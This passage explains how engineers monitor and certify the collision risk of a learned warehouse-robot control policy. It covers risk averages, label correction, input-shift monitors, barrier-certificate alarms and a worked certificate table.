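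*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) monitors the average risk since release. The alarm sounds when a lower limit on this average exceeds an upper limit on the original risk plus a tolerance. A long safe period can delay the alarm. If the robot completes 100,000 runs at a violation probability of 0.02% and the probability then jumps to 1%, the average passes 0.1% only after about 8,900 more runs, with about 89 more collisions. Starting a new average every week would shorten this delay.

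Monitoring near misses gives an earlier warning, but someone has to identify them. Zhang and colleagues reduce this work by correcting automatic labels with a small sample of human ones. Suppose software flags near misses in 3% of 10,000 runs. In 500 other runs, it flags 2.4%, while human reviewers find near misses in 2%. The software overcounts by 0.4 percentage points in that sample, so the corrected estimate is 2.6%. Monitoring without human labels requires assumptions about the model's errors that Zhang and colleagues consider hard to validate.

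Engineers can also look for unfamiliar inputs, which requires no labels. But a change in inputs does not measure the added risk. If situation x makes up a share P(x) of test runs and Q(x) of deployment runs, and its violation probability is r(x) in testing and r′(x) in deployment, then

change in risk = Σ [Q(x) − P(x)] · r(x) + Σ Q(x) · [r′(x) − r(x)].

An input monitor can estimate only Q(x) − P(x), the change in how often each input occurs. New uniforms may make every camera image look unfamiliar without making a collision more likely, so the monitor could raise a false alarm. It would miss worn brakes, which raise the collision risk r′(x) without changing the images.

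Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, monitor the barrier certificate itself. If the certificate is valid, the expected value of B never rises, so a persistent rise in B is evidence against the certificate. A simple version of their score is the current value of B divided by its starting value. If the certificate is valid, this score has at most a 5% chance of reaching 20 during a run. With the alarm set at 20, a run that starts at B = 0.001 triggers it at B = 0.02, far below the unsafe level of 1. Cao and colleagues stress that an alarm means the certificate has lost statistical support, and does not directly predict an accident.

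With 1,000 runs a day, this could cause up to 50 false alarms daily. To allow at most one every ten days, the engineers would have to raise the threshold from 20 to 10,000. B would then have to reach 10, so the alarm could come after the collision. Cao and colleagues use a more flexible score that adapts to the data. In a test with a learned robot-control model, combining their monitor with a planned intervention reduced the number of unsafe runs.

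Another option is to repeat part of the proof while the system runs. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, check the certificate's conditions only in a region just ahead of the system, which takes far less computation than checking every state.

*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) suggests taking the model offline and retraining it when a monitor raises an alarm. *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring* (2024) uses the states that a monitor flags to retrain both the policy and its barrier certificate. Both approaches produce a new policy, which needs its own test.

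### A certificate for the warehouse robot

The certificate below combines these kinds of evidence for the imaginary robot.

| Item | Content | Rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Policy 14, frozen before the test, with shield version 3 switched on | Data (software log) |
| Event | Contact with a person | Judgement, including that the bumper sensor misses no contact |
| Population | Day-shift delivery runs in Hall 2 | Judgement |
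| Sample | 6,000 fresh runs, no contacts | Data; their independence is a judgement |
| ε | 0.05% per run under test conditions | Data (calculated from the sample) |
| δ | 5%, chosen before the test | Judgement |
| Exposure | At most 30,000 runs | Judgement |
| Assumed shift | No kind of run becomes more than twice as common and nothing else changes, so the limit in deployment is 0.1% | Judgement, partly supported by counts of crowded runs |
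| Shield | Prevents contact if the brakes reach 2 m/s², the sensors detect everyone in time and nobody walks faster than 1.5 metres per second | Proof within the model; data for the brakes, judgement for the rest |
| Monitoring | Daily brake test, weekly count of crowded runs, contact alarm at a score of 20 | Data; the thresholds are judgements |
| Expiry | After 30 days or 30,000 runs, or at once if an alarm sounds, the brakes fail their test, the share of crowded runs more than doubles, or anyone changes the policy, shield, sensors or hall layout | Judgement |

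The shield was on during the test, so it does not lower the 0.05% any further. It does show which failures could lead to a contact, and the daily brake test can detect one of them before anyone gets hurt.

The 0.1% limit depends as much on the assumed shift as on the test. If some kind of run became four times as common, the limit would be 0.2%, and the engineers would need 12,000 clean test runs to bring it back to 0.1%.

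Even if every assumption holds, the certificate allows an average of up to 30 contacts in 30,000 runs. An owner who finds that unacceptable needs a longer test, a shorter deployment or stronger evidence for the shield's assumptions.
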